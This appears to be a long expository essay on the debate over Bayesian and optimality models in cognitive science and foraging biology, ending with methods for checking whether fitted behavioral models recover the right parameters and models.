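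Mozer, Pashler and Homaei then fitted the results equally well with a model that bases each prediction on two remembered cases. Bowers and Davis suggest that people could predict life spans with an even simpler rule, answering about 75 unless the man is already older, and otherwise adding a few years to his age. In 2009 Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish ran new experiments in which the Bayesian model outperformed the two-memory model. Bowers and Davis consider the two-memory model a straw man, since Mozer and colleagues had never meant it as a plausible theory. But the new experiments show that the models' predictions can differ enough for researchers to choose between them.

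Researchers got a clearer result when the experimenter had set the loss in advance. Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy had people touch a green target on a screen while avoiding overlapping red areas, with gains for hitting green and penalties for hitting red. People aimed almost exactly where a player with their accuracy should aim to win the most. But in that layout, the best aiming point always lay on an obvious line of symmetry. When Wu and colleagues moved it off the line, people did much worse as it got farther away. A simple rule, aiming along the line of symmetry, could explain both results. Because the experimenter had set the gains and penalties, it would have been harder to justify adjusting the loss to make people's behavior look optimal.

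Bowers and Davis argue that a non-Bayesian model better explains *probability matching*. If 70 percent of the cards in a deck have an A and the rest have a B, people tend to guess A about 70 percent of the time. This makes them right only 58 percent of the time, whereas always guessing A would make them right 70 percent of the time. Wozny, Beierholm and Shams argued that matching is nearly optimal for someone who thinks the cards follow a hidden pattern. But Koehler and James found that people went on matching even when they couldn't have used a pattern to predict the outcome. Bowers and Davis prefer a small neural network that behaves roughly like someone who repeats a guess after being right and switches after being wrong. Such a person always guesses whichever letter came up last, so they guess A 70 percent of the time.

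In reply, Griffiths and colleagues point to experiments in which people's answers match the posterior of a Bayesian model instead of the frequency of success. For example, when many people predict a life span, the spread of their answers resembles the posterior. A rule that only tracks past successes doesn't explain this. Each person might instead be drawing a single sample from their beliefs, which can be sensible if the benefit of thinking longer doesn't justify the effort. Griffiths and colleagues add that a version of the stay-or-switch rule can produce such samples, so the two explanations may be more similar than they seem.

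### Which tasks researchers report

In *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) argued that the choice of tasks can also make a theory look better than it is. Hamrick, Battaglia and Tenenbaum had asked people whether towers of blocks on a screen would fall. Their model assumed that people apply Newton's laws correctly but see the blocks' positions imprecisely, and it predicted the answers well. They took this as evidence that people generally use Newtonian principles in physical reasoning.

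Marcus and Davis applied the model to balance beams, which involve the same physics. For a wide range of arrangements, it predicted that people would always know which side would go down. Earlier experiments had shown that children and many adults get this wrong, often by counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the pivot. A false prediction from the model's main assumption is stronger evidence against it than showing that someone could have adjusted the model. But the beam and tower experiments tested different people, and Marcus and Davis acknowledge that the MIT-trained students in the tower study might have done better on the beams.

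They also listed findings from other fields where people seem to perform optimally, alongside findings where they don't. For example, people's forgetting seems well adapted to what they will need to remember, but eyewitnesses often misremember events. They worried that researchers mostly publish the successes. Their list shows that success on one task doesn't guarantee success on a related one, but because they chose the examples, it can't show how often Bayesian models fail.

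Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) responded to these criticisms in *Relevant and Robust*. In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis say they were criticized for omitting relevant papers and for concentrating on work that wasn't yet mature. They answer that most of the papers they discussed had appeared in leading journals, and that one of them, the study of everyday predictions, was among the papers its authors listed as their most important.

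That study also asked people to guess the length of a poem from the position of a friend's favorite line, such as the fifth. The Bayesian model used the lengths of poems in an online collection and assumed that any line was equally likely to be the favorite. Marcus and Davis checked this assumption against a list of favorite passages and found that most were first or last lines, with last lines about twice as common as first lines. A model that takes this into account makes very different predictions. They also found that plotting the total length of the poem had made the original fit look closer than it was, because the total includes the lines up to the favorite, which people already know about. The model was much less accurate about how many lines were left.

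The movie question asked people to predict a film's total earnings from its earnings so far. The model assumed people were equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its earnings. But blockbusters earn much of their money right away. *The Dark Knight* earned $158 million of its $533 million in three days, so hardly anyone would have heard about it when its earnings were only $10 million. With a more realistic assumption, the best predictions would be lower and people's answers would be too high.

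In these cases, Marcus and Davis compared a disputed assumption with facts about the world, and this weakened the claim of optimality. However, people may not know where favorite lines usually fall, and someone with a mistaken belief about this could still combine it with other knowledge in a Bayesian way. To test that, researchers would have to measure what people believe, as Marcus and Davis say.

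### How the choice rule changes the prediction

Marcus and Davis also showed how much can depend on the choice rule. In an experiment by Frank and Goodman, participants saw a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker used the word "blue" to refer to one of them, and participants divided $100 among the objects according to which they thought the speaker meant.

"Blue" applies to two objects and "circle" to only one. Frank and Goodman assumed that speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are. A speaker who means the blue circle then says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third of the time. But a speaker might always choose the most specific word, and a listener might bet everything on the likeliest object instead of dividing the money. The predicted bets after the word "blue" depend on these choices:

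| How the speaker chooses words | How the listener bets | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to specificity | In proportion to probability | $43 | $57 |
| Always the most specific word | Either way | $100 | $0 |
| In proportion to specificity | Everything on the likeliest object | $0 | $100 |

The rule in the first row fits the data almost perfectly, but Marcus and Davis argue that it is harder to justify as optimal, because decision theory usually recommends choosing the best option every time. They also blame the wording of the experiment. Frank and Goodman told participants playing the speaker to divide $100 between the words according to how likely they would be to use each one, and the participants put 67 percent on "circle." Marcus and Davis suspect that everyone would have said "circle" if asked which word they would use. They didn't test this, though doing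 so would have directly measured the disputed rule.

Other studies used other rules. The tower model used the most probable answer, while the model of everyday predictions used the median. Marcus and Davis later conceded that Goodman and colleagues had consistently used a softmax rule in their work on communication, rather than choosing a new rule to suit each experiment. But Marcus and Davis found no principle for choosing rules in other fields. One model of how people predict a bouncing ball always used the best answer, while a model of a very similar task used two softmax rules with four parameters fitted to the data.

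The list of hypotheses that a model assumes people consider can be just as flexible. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz explained babies' reactions to squeaky toys using a model in which the babies consider four hypotheses. Marcus and Davis counted 43 hypotheses that seemed about equally plausible, and more than 7,500 Bayesian models that a theorist could have built from them. Their count doesn't show how many of those models would have fitted the babies' behavior.

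### Fundamentalism and enlightenment

Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, thought that modelers could reduce this freedom by paying more attention to mechanisms. They used "Bayesian Fundamentalism" to mean explaining behavior from the task and the environment alone, with little interest in how the mind works. Their alternative was "Bayesian Enlightenment," in which modelers treat their assumptions as claims about the mind and connect them to evidence about mental processes and the brain. As Hahn summarizes their case, fundamentalist models have too few constraints because modelers usually measure neither the process nor the environment. Jones and Love also complained that modelers rarely compare Bayesian models with each other, so a very different set of assumptions might fit just as well.

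Several leading modelers, among them Chater, Griffiths and Tenenbaum, replied that Bayesian fundamentalists do not exist. Bowers and Davis doubt this and quote the psychologist John Anderson, who wrote in 1990 that a rational theory "focuses us on what is outside the head rather than what is inside." But a researcher can start from the environment without believing nothing else matters. Griffiths and colleagues compare Bayesian models to aerodynamics, which helps explain how birds fly without describing their muscles. They expect a complete account to need both kinds of explanation.

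They also cite work that links the two. Shi and colleagues showed that a person could approximate some Bayesian models by remembering past examples and giving more weight to those that resemble the present case. The stored examples serve as the prior and their similarity to the present case as the likelihood. Researchers can separately test the claims such a theory makes about memory. The research on perceived speed moved in the same direction by using the responses of neurons to choose the shape of the noise function.

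### Models with little or nothing to adjust

Griffiths and colleagues accept that Bayesian models can have many adjustable parts but deny that they have more than other models. Someone who builds a neural network must also choose its structure, learning rule, starting point and training examples. Griffiths and colleagues think the choices in Bayesian models attract more criticism because modelers have to state them openly. Bowers and Davis answer that they never claimed Bayesian models were more flexible and only challenged modelers who claimed theirs were less flexible. That is true of their remarks about free parameters. But in their original article they also argued that Bayesian models are harder to refute because they make fewer predictions, for example about reaction times or the effects of brain damage.

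Hahn argues that critics often confuse flexibility with vagueness. Unlike a vague theory, a flexible one makes definite predictions once researchers set its parameters. Anderson's model of how people sort objects into categories has a parameter c, the prior probability that two objects belong together. A high c produces a few large categories, and a low c produces many small ones. Researchers can still test the model by comparing its predictions for each c with people's choices. Pothos and colleagues did this and found that other models performed better.

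Other Bayesian models have no free parameters. Hahn describes experiments from the 1960s in which people drew colored poker chips from bags and judged which bag the chips came from. The experimenters had filled the bags, so they knew the prior and the likelihood, and Bayes' rule gave one answer. In a later study by Harris and Hahn, people used the reports of unreliable witnesses to judge where a body was likely to be, and the task again supplied all the probabilities. The critics' case studies can show that a particular model got its fit from assumptions chosen to suit the data, but not that models like these did, because the researcher had nothing to choose.

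Bowers and Davis themselves discuss another such case, in which Ernst and Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge by sight, by touch or by both. Ernst and Banks measured how reliable each sense was alone, and added visual noise in some conditions to make sight less reliable. From these measurements they calculated how much weight people should give each sense when using both. For example, if the variance of the errors is 1 for sight and 4 for touch, sight should get 80 percent of the weight. People's judgments came very close to the predictions. Bowers and Davis object that a non-Bayesian process could combine the senses in the same way. This is a fair point about how the brain does it, but the fit is still impressive because the weights came from separate measurements.

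## Optimality as a research strategy rather than a claim about the mind

Critics of Bayesian models complained that modelers would change the prior, the loss function or the choice rule but never give up the claim that people are optimal. Many defenders accept this description and see nothing wrong with it. In their view, a researcher assumes optimality to find out what an animal is optimizing and under which limits. The researcher uses data to test the proposed goal and limits, not the assumption of optimality.

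The biologist Alex Kacelnik used this strategy on starlings in 1984. Parent starlings carry insect larvae to the nest in their beaks, and the fuller the beak gets, the more slowly they can pick up the next one. Kacelnik trained the birds to collect mealworms from a feeder that dropped them at longer and longer intervals, and he varied its distance from the nest. He then worked out the best load for each distance under several possible goals. The starlings brought back larger loads from farther away, and the sizes closely matched those that would gain the most energy per unit of time. Other goals, such as gaining the most energy per unit of energy used, fitted less well. Because Kacelnik controlled the distance and the timing of the worms, there was little he could adjust to make the model fit except the goal.

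### Anderson's steps

In 1990 John Anderson turned this strategy into a procedure for studying the mind, which he called rational analysis. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, list its six steps:

1. Specify the goals of the mental system under study.
2. Model the environment to which evolution and learning have adapted it.
3. Assume as little as possible about its computational limits.
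4. Derive the best behavior from the first three steps.
5. Compare this behavior with the experimental literature.
6. If the predictions are wrong, revise the assumptions and repeat.

Unlike in IRL, the researcher proposes the goal first. In Anderson's model of how people sort objects into categories, for example, the goal is to predict features they haven't seen yet, such as whether an unfamiliar animal bites. Hahn notes that categories could serve other purposes, so this proposal might be wrong, and step five tests it. A researcher who infers the goal from people's sorting has already used that evidence and needs other data for step five.

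Lieder and Griffiths defend the assumption of optimality by pointing out that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given observation. Researchers need some principle to narrow the search, and people do perform nearly optimally in many natural tasks of perception and movement. But step three causes trouble when people make mistakes because they have too little time or memory. Resource-rational analysis therefore replaces it with explicit assumptions about which mental operations a person can perform and what they cost. Among the strategies the brain can carry out, the best one maximizes

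expected utility of the result − expected cost of the computation

Making a decision takes time and mental effort that the person could have used for something else. Lieder and Griffiths don't think people work out in their heads which strategy makes the best use of that time and effort. They propose that people have already acquired good, often simple strategies for most decisions through evolution, development and learning.

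They also relax the standard in two ways. People don't know everything about their environment, so the strategy only has to be the best one given their information. Evolution and learning have limits too, so Lieder and Griffiths don't expect anyone's strategies to be perfectly resource-rational. Both concessions are reasonable, but they make it harder to say which behavior would count against the approach.

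### Deciding when to stop looking

One model Lieder and Griffiths discuss concerns quick decisions about what we see. Suppose a person watches a cloud of moving dots and has to say whether more are moving left or right. Each correct answer earns a point, and a new trial follows each answer, so faster decisions leave time for more trials. The assumed goal is to earn as many points per minute as possible.

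The next step is to assume a mental procedure. In the *drift-diffusion model*, the person keeps a running total of noisy evidence, adding evidence for one direction and subtracting evidence for the other, and answers when the total is far enough from zero. Bogacz and colleagues showed in 2006 that no other procedure reaches a given accuracy faster. If the evidence arrives at an average rate A with noise c, and the person answers when the total reaches z in either direction, the error rate e and the average decision time t are

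e = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az/c²))

t = (z/A)(1 − 2e)

Let D be the rest of the time each trial takes, including the wait for the next one. The person then earns (1 − e)/(t + D) points per second. This table gives the results when D is 2 seconds and the dots are clear enough that the best threshold produces 10 percent errors:

| Threshold z | Errors | Decision time | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the best | 25% | 0.11 s | 21.3 |
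| The best | 10% | 0.34 s | 23.0 |
| 1.5 times the best | 4% | 0.60 s | 22.3 |
| Twice the best | 1% | 0.84 s | 20.9 |

Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero, and then eliminating A, c and z, gives a relationship between speed and errors:

t/D = 1 / [1/(e log((1 − e)/e)) + 1/(1 − 2e)]

This formula has no adjustable parameters, so anyone who errs on 10 percent of trials should spend 17 percent as long deciding as on the rest of the trial, however good their eyesight is.

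People don't behave this way. Lieder and Griffiths report that they gather too much evidence before answering, like the person in the lower rows of the table. Researchers then revise the analysis, and they have considered at least two ways to do so. People may want to be right as well as to earn points, which would change the goal. Someone whose threshold is twice the best one would be optimal if every mistake felt like losing 4.8 points. Or people may be unable to judge exactly how long the trials take, which would change the assumed limits. They would then be unsure where the best threshold is and should err on the high side, because the table shows that a threshold 50 percent too high loses 3 percent of the points, while one 50 percent too low loses 7 percent.

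Balci and colleagues compared these explanations in 2011 by giving people many sessions of practice. A preference for accuracy explained most of the early excess caution, but that preference shrank greatly with practice. With the clearer displays, people ended up close to the best tradeoff, and uncertainty about time could account for the remaining gap.

According to Lieder and Griffiths, researchers may stop revising a model even when people still fall well short of it, as long as they have made reasonable attempts to base the model's limits on evidence. The researchers would then conclude that people don't make the best use of their resources in that task. So the method can count against optimality in a particular case, provided researchers are willing to stop revising.

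### The argument over adaptation

Biologists had argued about the same strategy a decade before Anderson. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared many biological traits to the spandrels of St. Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches that support its dome. These spaces are a by-product of putting a dome on rounded arches, but the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of ignoring such by-products and of inventing a new adaptive story whenever an old one failed.

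One of Gould and Lewontin's examples came from David Barash, who placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, once before the eggs appeared and twice afterward. The resident males attacked the dummy and their own mates less after the eggs appeared. Barash reasoned that a rival threatens a male's paternity mainly before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had simply learned that the dummy was harmless, which Barash could have checked by showing it to other males for the first time after laying. When Morton and colleagues tried a similar experiment on eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. The researchers proposed that females might be harder to replace in that species, so males couldn't afford to drive them away. Gould and Lewontin objected that this explanation had been added to protect the original one.

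John Maynard Smith had published what became the standard defense a year earlier. He argued that a test of an optimality model tests the model's specific assumptions about what selection favors, which options are open to the animal and how it inherits its traits, rather than whether nature optimizes. In 1990 he and Geoffrey Parker again argued that such models are meant to improve our understanding of particular adaptations and the constraints on them, not to prove that natural selection produces optimal results.

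*Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses*, a UC Santa Cruz course text, considers Gould and Lewontin's picture of the field a caricature but credits them with making biologists examine their methods more closely. Their worry persisted after Maynard Smith's defense. Russell Gray objected in 1986 that nobody could ever reject optimality, because a researcher can always add another plausible constraint. In 1987, Pierce and Ollason published an article titled *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*.

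Another critic, Ward, complained in 1992 that optimal foraging theory had no rivals and proposed satisficing, which means settling for the first option that is good enough. Nonacs and Dill replied that the theory already generates plenty of competing hypotheses, and that satisficing is either trivial or a special case of the theory. The psychologists Lieder and Griffiths later gave the second point some support, citing a 2011 proof by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing is the best strategy in certain problems where information is costly. But if optimality theory includes satisficing as a special case, evidence for satisficing can't count against it. Any test has to examine the particular costs that would make satisficing the best choice.

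### How well foraging models predict

Biologists have tested foraging models often enough to give this defense a track record. The best-known model concerns diet. Suppose a predator encounters large prey that provide 10 units of energy and take 5 seconds to handle, and small prey that provide 2 units and take 2 seconds. A small item therefore yields 1 unit per second of handling. If it takes S seconds to find a large one, the predator does better by ignoring small prey whenever

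10/(5 + S) > 1

If S is less than 5 seconds, the predator should never eat small prey, however many there are, and if S is more than 5 seconds, it should eat every one it meets. The predictions that the switch is sharp and that the number of small prey doesn't matter could both easily turn out to be wrong.

Berec and colleagues (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, offered birds two kinds of prey in random order. The birds ate the more profitable kind 95 percent of the time. When that kind was common enough that the model predicted they would ignore the other, their behavior differed from eating everything in 67 percent of cases. But they never gave up the less profitable prey completely. The model roughly predicted the direction of the change but not its sharpness.

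In 2001 Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed tests of diet theory and found that it did worse when the prey could move. Mussels stay in place, and *The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour* describes a classic experiment in which shore crabs with an unlimited supply of mussels chose ones close to the size the theory predicted.

Hossie, Chan and Murray (2021), in *Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence*, summarize Sih and Christensen's two explanations for the failures. One is that researchers often time how long a predator handles its prey after capture but leave out the chase. The other is that a predator's diet may depend more on which prey escape than on which it chooses. Under the first explanation, researchers can keep the model and correct the measurement. Under the second, the diet may reveal little about what the predator prefers, which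 is a serious problem for anyone inferring a reward from it.

Hossie and colleagues gave dragonfly nymphs two kinds of tadpoles, palatable leopard frogs and unpalatable toads. In preliminary trials with single tadpoles, the nymphs took an average of 448 seconds to capture a frog and 190 to capture a toad, but about the same time to eat either. They ate the frogs completely and left about a fifth of each toad. With both kinds offered together, the nymphs took disproportionately many toads when prey were scarce and disproportionately many frogs when prey were plentiful, whatever the ratio of frogs to toads. A researcher who saw only the scarce condition and ignored the difficulty of catching frogs might infer that the nymphs like toads. Adding frogs also halved the estimated handling time for toads, although the simple diet model treats handling time as a fixed property of the prey.

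A related model, the marginal value theorem, predicts how long an animal should search one patch of food before moving to the next. The animal should leave when its rate of gain falls to the average across the environment, including the time spent traveling. Nonacs (2001) reviewed quantitative tests and found that animals departed from the predicted optimum in 23 of 26 studies, mostly by staying too long. He points out that payoffs are hard to measure, both for researchers and for the animals. But random measurement errors would make animals seem to leave too early about as often as too late, so the pattern suggests that the simple model leaves something out. *Optimal Foraging*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1977 study in which Cowie found that great tits also stayed longer than the simplest model predicted. Including the energy used in traveling and searching made the predictions much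 more accurate.

The defense has a mixed record. Researchers have learned from the failures, such as the importance of the chase, but the precise quantitative predictions were often wrong. A researcher who assumed optimality and inferred the animal's goal from such data would have mistaken many of these errors for preferences the animal didn't have.

### When a revision counts as progress

In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos published a way to judge research programs that protect their main assumption. In his account, every program has a hard core that its members agree not to question and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they revise when predictions fail. His account therefore lets researchers keep optimality even when their predictions fail. But he called a series of revisions progressive only if it predicts new facts and some of these predictions come true. A program is degenerating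 if its revisions only accommodate failed predictions.

Elie Zahar later argued that a fact can count as new even if everyone already knew it, as long as nobody used it to build the theory. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades before general relativity explained it. By the same reasoning, a resource-rational model can gain support from a familiar bias, but only if the modeler didn't choose the costs to produce that bias.

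Honeybee research is a good example of progress. Bees usually return to the hive before their crops are full, although they would carry more if they were maximizing energy gained per unit of time, the goal that worked for starlings. In 1985 Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston found that the bees' loads fit a different goal, maximizing energy gained per unit of energy used. At that point, the researchers had only replaced a goal that failed with one that fit. But the new goal would make sense if hard flying wears bees out, because a worker that uses energy efficiently could then deliver more nectar over her life. Wolf and Schmid-Hempel later put small weights on bees' backs and found that the bees died sooner. This evidence came from the bees' life spans rather than from the loads that had suggested the new goal.

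Morton and colleagues' proposal about bluebirds could have led to similar progress if someone had counted the unpaired females of both species. Without that count, it only reconciled two results. The two explanations of people's caution about moving dots also differ in how much researchers can check. A penalty of 4.8 points per mistake can match one person's threshold, but some other penalty could match nearly any higher threshold. To test whether uncertainty about time explains the caution, researchers can measure how accurately each person judges durations in a separate task, then predict who will be the most cautious.

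Lakatos didn't say how long scientists should wait for a degenerating program to recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, scientists can't use the criterion to decide when to give up on a program. The criterion is more useful for judging a single revision, since we can ask what the new assumption predicts besides the result that prompted it.

### When the cost of thinking is also unknown

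The cost of computation deserves particular care because a researcher can rarely observe it. Suppose a person can solve a problem carefully and be right 90 percent of the time, or quickly and be right 70 percent of the time. If a correct answer is worth w to them and the careful method takes extra effort worth k, they should be careful when

0.2w > k

If a researcher infers both w and k from this choice, the choice can't prove them wrong. When the person is careful, the researcher can conclude that the answer matters to them or that thinking comes easily, and when the person is careless, that the answer matters little or that thinking is hard.

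Paying the person makes a real test possible, even if the researcher knows nothing about the cost of thinking. Let C(p) be the cost of reaching accuracy p, and suppose the person chooses accuracy p₁ when a correct answer pays $1 and p₂ when it pays $10. If both choices are optimal, neither can be improved by switching to the other:

p₁ − C(p₁) ≥ p₂ − C(p₂)

10p₂ − C(p₂) ≥ 10p₁ − C(p₁)

Adding these inequalities cancels the costs and leaves 9(p₂ − p₁) ≥ 0. Accuracy therefore can't fall when the payment rises, whatever the cost function is. Caplin and Dean published general conditions of this kind in 2015.

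The prediction sometimes fails. In a 2009 study, Ariely and colleagues offered villagers in India bonuses for doing well at various games, and those who could earn the most generally did worst. A defender of resource rationality could reply that large bonuses make people anxious and that anxiety makes thinking harder, so the bonuses also changed the cost function. By Lakatos's criterion, this reply would be progress if it led to a successful prediction, for instance that other sources of equal anxiety impair performance just as much.

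If the researcher infers the rewards too, the test disappears. With unknown rewards w₁ and w₂ in place of $1 and $10, the same algebra gives

(w₂ − w₁)(p₂ − p₁) ≥ 0

If someone's accuracy fell, researchers could explain it by assuming that the person cared less about the answer that paid more. This preference would be odd, but the fit would not rule it out.

An inferred cost of effort gains support if it correctly predicts behavior on another task. Suppose a careful method raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, and a person starts using it when a correct answer pays $2. Avoiding the extra effort must then be worth about $0.40 to them. If another problem offers the same gain in accuracy but takes twice as many extra steps, and each step takes the same effort, the person should switch at $4. A switch at $2.50 would show that something in the account was wrong.

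### Keeping the model without the optimality

In a 2017 paper on Bayesian models, Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers distinguish models that serve as a standard of optimal reasoning from models that only describe how people reason. In a descriptive model, the prior doesn't have to match the environment or be one a rational person ought to have. Researchers can estimate it from people's answers, like any other psychological quantity, then judge the model with ordinary methods of model comparison.

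In the study of everyday predictions, for example, a descriptive modeler would choose the prior for life spans by finding the average and spread that best fit people's answers, rather than using real data. If people think men live to 85 on average, they are mistaken, but this doesn't count against the model. However, the modeler can't claim that people know the true distribution or use it well.

The remaining claim is that people combine one set of beliefs with what they are told according to Bayes' rule. This can still be false, since a prior with two adjustable numbers might not fit people's answers for all five ages in the study. If it did, the same prior should also predict what people would say about a man of 70. A prior with a separate adjustable number for every possible life span would be much harder to refute, even if it were called descriptive.

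A researcher can treat an inferred reward the same way. The psychologist who assigns the mouse a reward of 1 for the food chamber doesn't have to claim that this is the right amount for a mouse to value food, or that evolution made it so. Without such a claim, the psychologist can't explain why the mouse has this reward and not another, but can still claim that the mouse's choices depend on the food, and test that by swapping the tunnels.

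## Simulations that test whether the method could find the right answer

The psychologist can program a simulated mouse with a food reward of 1, record its choices and see whether the method returns 1. They can't check the method's answer this way with a real mouse, because they can't observe its reward directly. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain how to use such simulations to check estimates, comparisons between models and the behavior of the winning model. Researchers can run many of these simulations before collecting data, while they can still change the experiment.

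### Recovering a known reward

In *parameter recovery*, the researcher simulates data with known parameter values, fits the model to those data, and compares the fitted values with the true ones. For example, a simulated mouse with a food reward of w = 1 takes the striped tunnel 71 percent of the time. The psychologist simulates 100 choices with that probability and finds the w that makes them most likely. Over many repetitions, the estimates center on 1, and about 95 percent of them fall in the range 0.5–1.5. With 1,000 choices per mouse, the range narrows to 0.85–1.15. So 100 choices are enough to show that this mouse likes food, but not to distinguish it reliably from a mouse whose food reward is 1.3.

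The same experiment works badly for a mouse that loves food. At w = 5, the simulated mouse takes the striped tunnel 99 percent of the time, and in about a third of the simulations it never takes the plain one in 100 steps. In those simulations, the likelihood keeps rising as w increases, so the best-fitting reward is infinite.

Wilson and Collins found a similar limit in a simulated gambling task. Participants choose between two slot machines that pay out 20 and 80 percent of the time, and must learn which is better. The model has a learning rate, which sets how far each result shifts a machine's estimated value, and the softmax noise σ. In 1,000 simulations with 1,000 choices each, the fitted values agreed fairly well with the true ones when σ was between 0.1 and 1. Outside this range, the estimates of both σ and the learning rate got worse. Wilson and Collins therefore advise researchers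 to simulate the range of values they find in real participants.

Published studies often summarize recovery by the correlation between true and fitted values. In *How the self-concept structures social role learning*, the correlations for the best model were 0.948 and 0.996. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* reports correlations above 0.76 for most parameters but only 0.492 for the one that sets how quickly habits form, and advises caution in interpreting that parameter. A correlation of 0.492 means the true values account for only about a quarter of the variation in the estimates. A high correlation can also be misleading, since estimates that are all double the true values would correlate perfectly with them. Wilson and Collins recommend plotting the estimates against the true values.

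Poor recovery may come from the fitting software. Fitting programs adjust the parameters until no small change improves the likelihood, so they can stop at one peak when a higher one exists elsewhere. The usual remedy is to start the search from many random points. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, developed another remedy for models of how people and animals learn from rewards. These models assume that the influence of a past reward shrinks by a constant proportion at each step. The new method requires only that this influence never grows, which leaves no lower peaks where the search could stop. On simulated and real choices, it did about as well as the best existing methods and took much less time.

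### Why choices can't separate reward from noise

Some parameters are impossible to recover with any software or any amount of data. Suppose V and Q solve the soft Bellman equation for a reward r and noise σ. If we multiply both r and σ by a positive number c, then cV and cQ solve the new equation:

cσ log Σ exp(cQ(s,a)/(cσ)) = c × σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ) = cV(s)

Multiplying every reward and the noise σ by the same positive constant c leaves every choice probability unchanged, because the softmax then uses cQ/(cσ), which equals Q/σ. For example, a mouse with a food reward of 1 and noise of 1 has the same choice probabilities as one with a food reward of 3 and noise of 3.

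A recovery test would expose this. If the psychologist simulated mice with many combinations of reward and noise and tried to estimate both, the estimated ratio would be accurate, but the separate estimates would depend on where the search started. More choices would make the ratio more precise without helping to separate the two.

Researchers avoid the problem by fixing one of the numbers. Wilson and Collins set the value of a payout to 1 and estimate the noise, while Zhu and colleagues fix the noise and estimate the person's sensitivity to reward. For one person, this is only a choice of units, but it matters in comparisons between people. Suppose patients choose the better slot machine less consistently than healthy volunteers. Researchers can infer only that the patients have a lower ratio of reward sensitivity to noise, but those who fix the noise would report that the patients care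 less about rewards, and those who fix the reward would report that the patients choose more randomly.

Comparing two rewards for the same animal is safer. If a mouse's choices among foods are as noisy as its choices among drinks, the noise cancels out, and the choices show how much more the mouse likes one thing than another.

Parameters can also trade off partially, so that an error in one offsets much of an error in another. To detect this, Wilson and Collins suggest simulating participants whose parameters are unrelated and checking whether the estimates are correlated. If they are, a similar correlation in real data may come from the fitting rather than the participants.

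### Recovering the right model

*Model recovery* asks whether a comparison would pick the model that produced the data. The animal in the two-chamber box provides an example. One model lets its reward depend only on the chamber, and the other adds a cost for moving. The model with the moving cost can always fit at least as well, so the comparison has to penalize its extra parameter. A common score that does this is the Bayesian information criterion:

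BIC = −2 log L + k log T

Here L is the likelihood at the best-fitting values, k is the number of free parameters and T is the number of choices. The preferred model has the lowest score. With 1,000 choices, including the moving cost lowers the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 3.5.

The psychologist simulates many animals of each kind, fits both models to every record and counts the winners. The result is a *confusion matrix*. For records of 1,000 steps it would look roughly like this:

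| Simulated animal | Chamber-only model wins | Model with a moving cost wins |
|---|---|---|
| Likes B, doesn't mind moving | 99% | 1% |
| Likes B, dislikes moving | 40% | 60% |

The animal that dislikes moving behaves like the original, choosing B 80 percent of the time from A and 90 percent from B. It spends only about 110 of its 1,000 steps in A, often too few to show that its odds of choosing B differ between the chambers. With 100 steps in total, the correct model would be selected less than a fifth of the time.

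Each row gives the chance that each model wins for a known kind of animal. With a real animal, the psychologist knows which model won and wants to know which kind of animal it is, so they have to read down the columns. If both kinds were equally likely beforehand, a win for the moving cost makes it 98 percent likely (60 out of 61) that the animal dislikes moving. A win for the chamber-only model makes it only 71 percent likely (99 out of 139) that it doesn't. A win for the moving cost is therefore strong evidence that the animal dislikes moving, but a loss is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

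The two readings differed even more in Wilson and Collins's slot machine task, where they simulated 100 data sets from each of five models. The simplest model presses buttons at random, and the most complex combines learning from payouts with a tendency to repeat past choices. BIC identified all the random data sets but only 30 percent of those from the complex model. When BIC chose the random model, however, the chance that this model had produced the data was only 54 percent, because BIC also chose it for many data sets from noisy learners. The chance was 97 percent when BIC chose the complex model. Recovery improved greatly when they simulated less noisy participants, so a confusion matrix is useful only if its simulated participants are about as noisy as the real ones.

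Researchers have used this check on inferred rewards too. *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, a study of people, simulated 150 data sets from each of its IRL models and fitted every model to each data set. It then repeated the comparison on random subsets of 50 to see how stable the results were.

Simulations can also help researchers decide how many participants they need. In 2025 Piray estimated that roughly 60 to 80 percent of computational modeling studies had too little statistical power. *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies* replies that power depends on how strongly the population favors one model over the others, and that Piray didn't adequately justify the strength he assumed, but it doesn't claim that the studies were large enough. *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational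 model selection* finds some of his assumptions too pessimistic and others too optimistic, so the true percentage could be higher or lower.

Piray also warned that many studies assume the same model applies to every participant, which can produce very high rates of false positives. Under this assumption, models are compared by adding up the evidence from all participants. If the data from each of 19 people favor one model by 1 unit of log-likelihood, and the data from one more person favor its rival by 25, the total favors the rival by 6 units. That is odds of about 400 to 1 for a model that describes only one person in 20.

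### Running the fitted model forward

A model can outperform every rival model and still fail to produce the behavior the researcher wanted to explain. In 2017, Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin proposed testing for this by simulating the fitted model and rejecting it if the behavior doesn't appear.

In one of Wilson and Collins's examples, a simulated learner stands in for a participant in a reversal task, where the better of two options becomes the worse one partway through. The learner learns of the change from the payouts and switches. One candidate model repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure. The other ignores rewards and tends to repeat the participant's recent choices. This second model gets the better score, but when it runs on its own, it can't switch when the better option changes.

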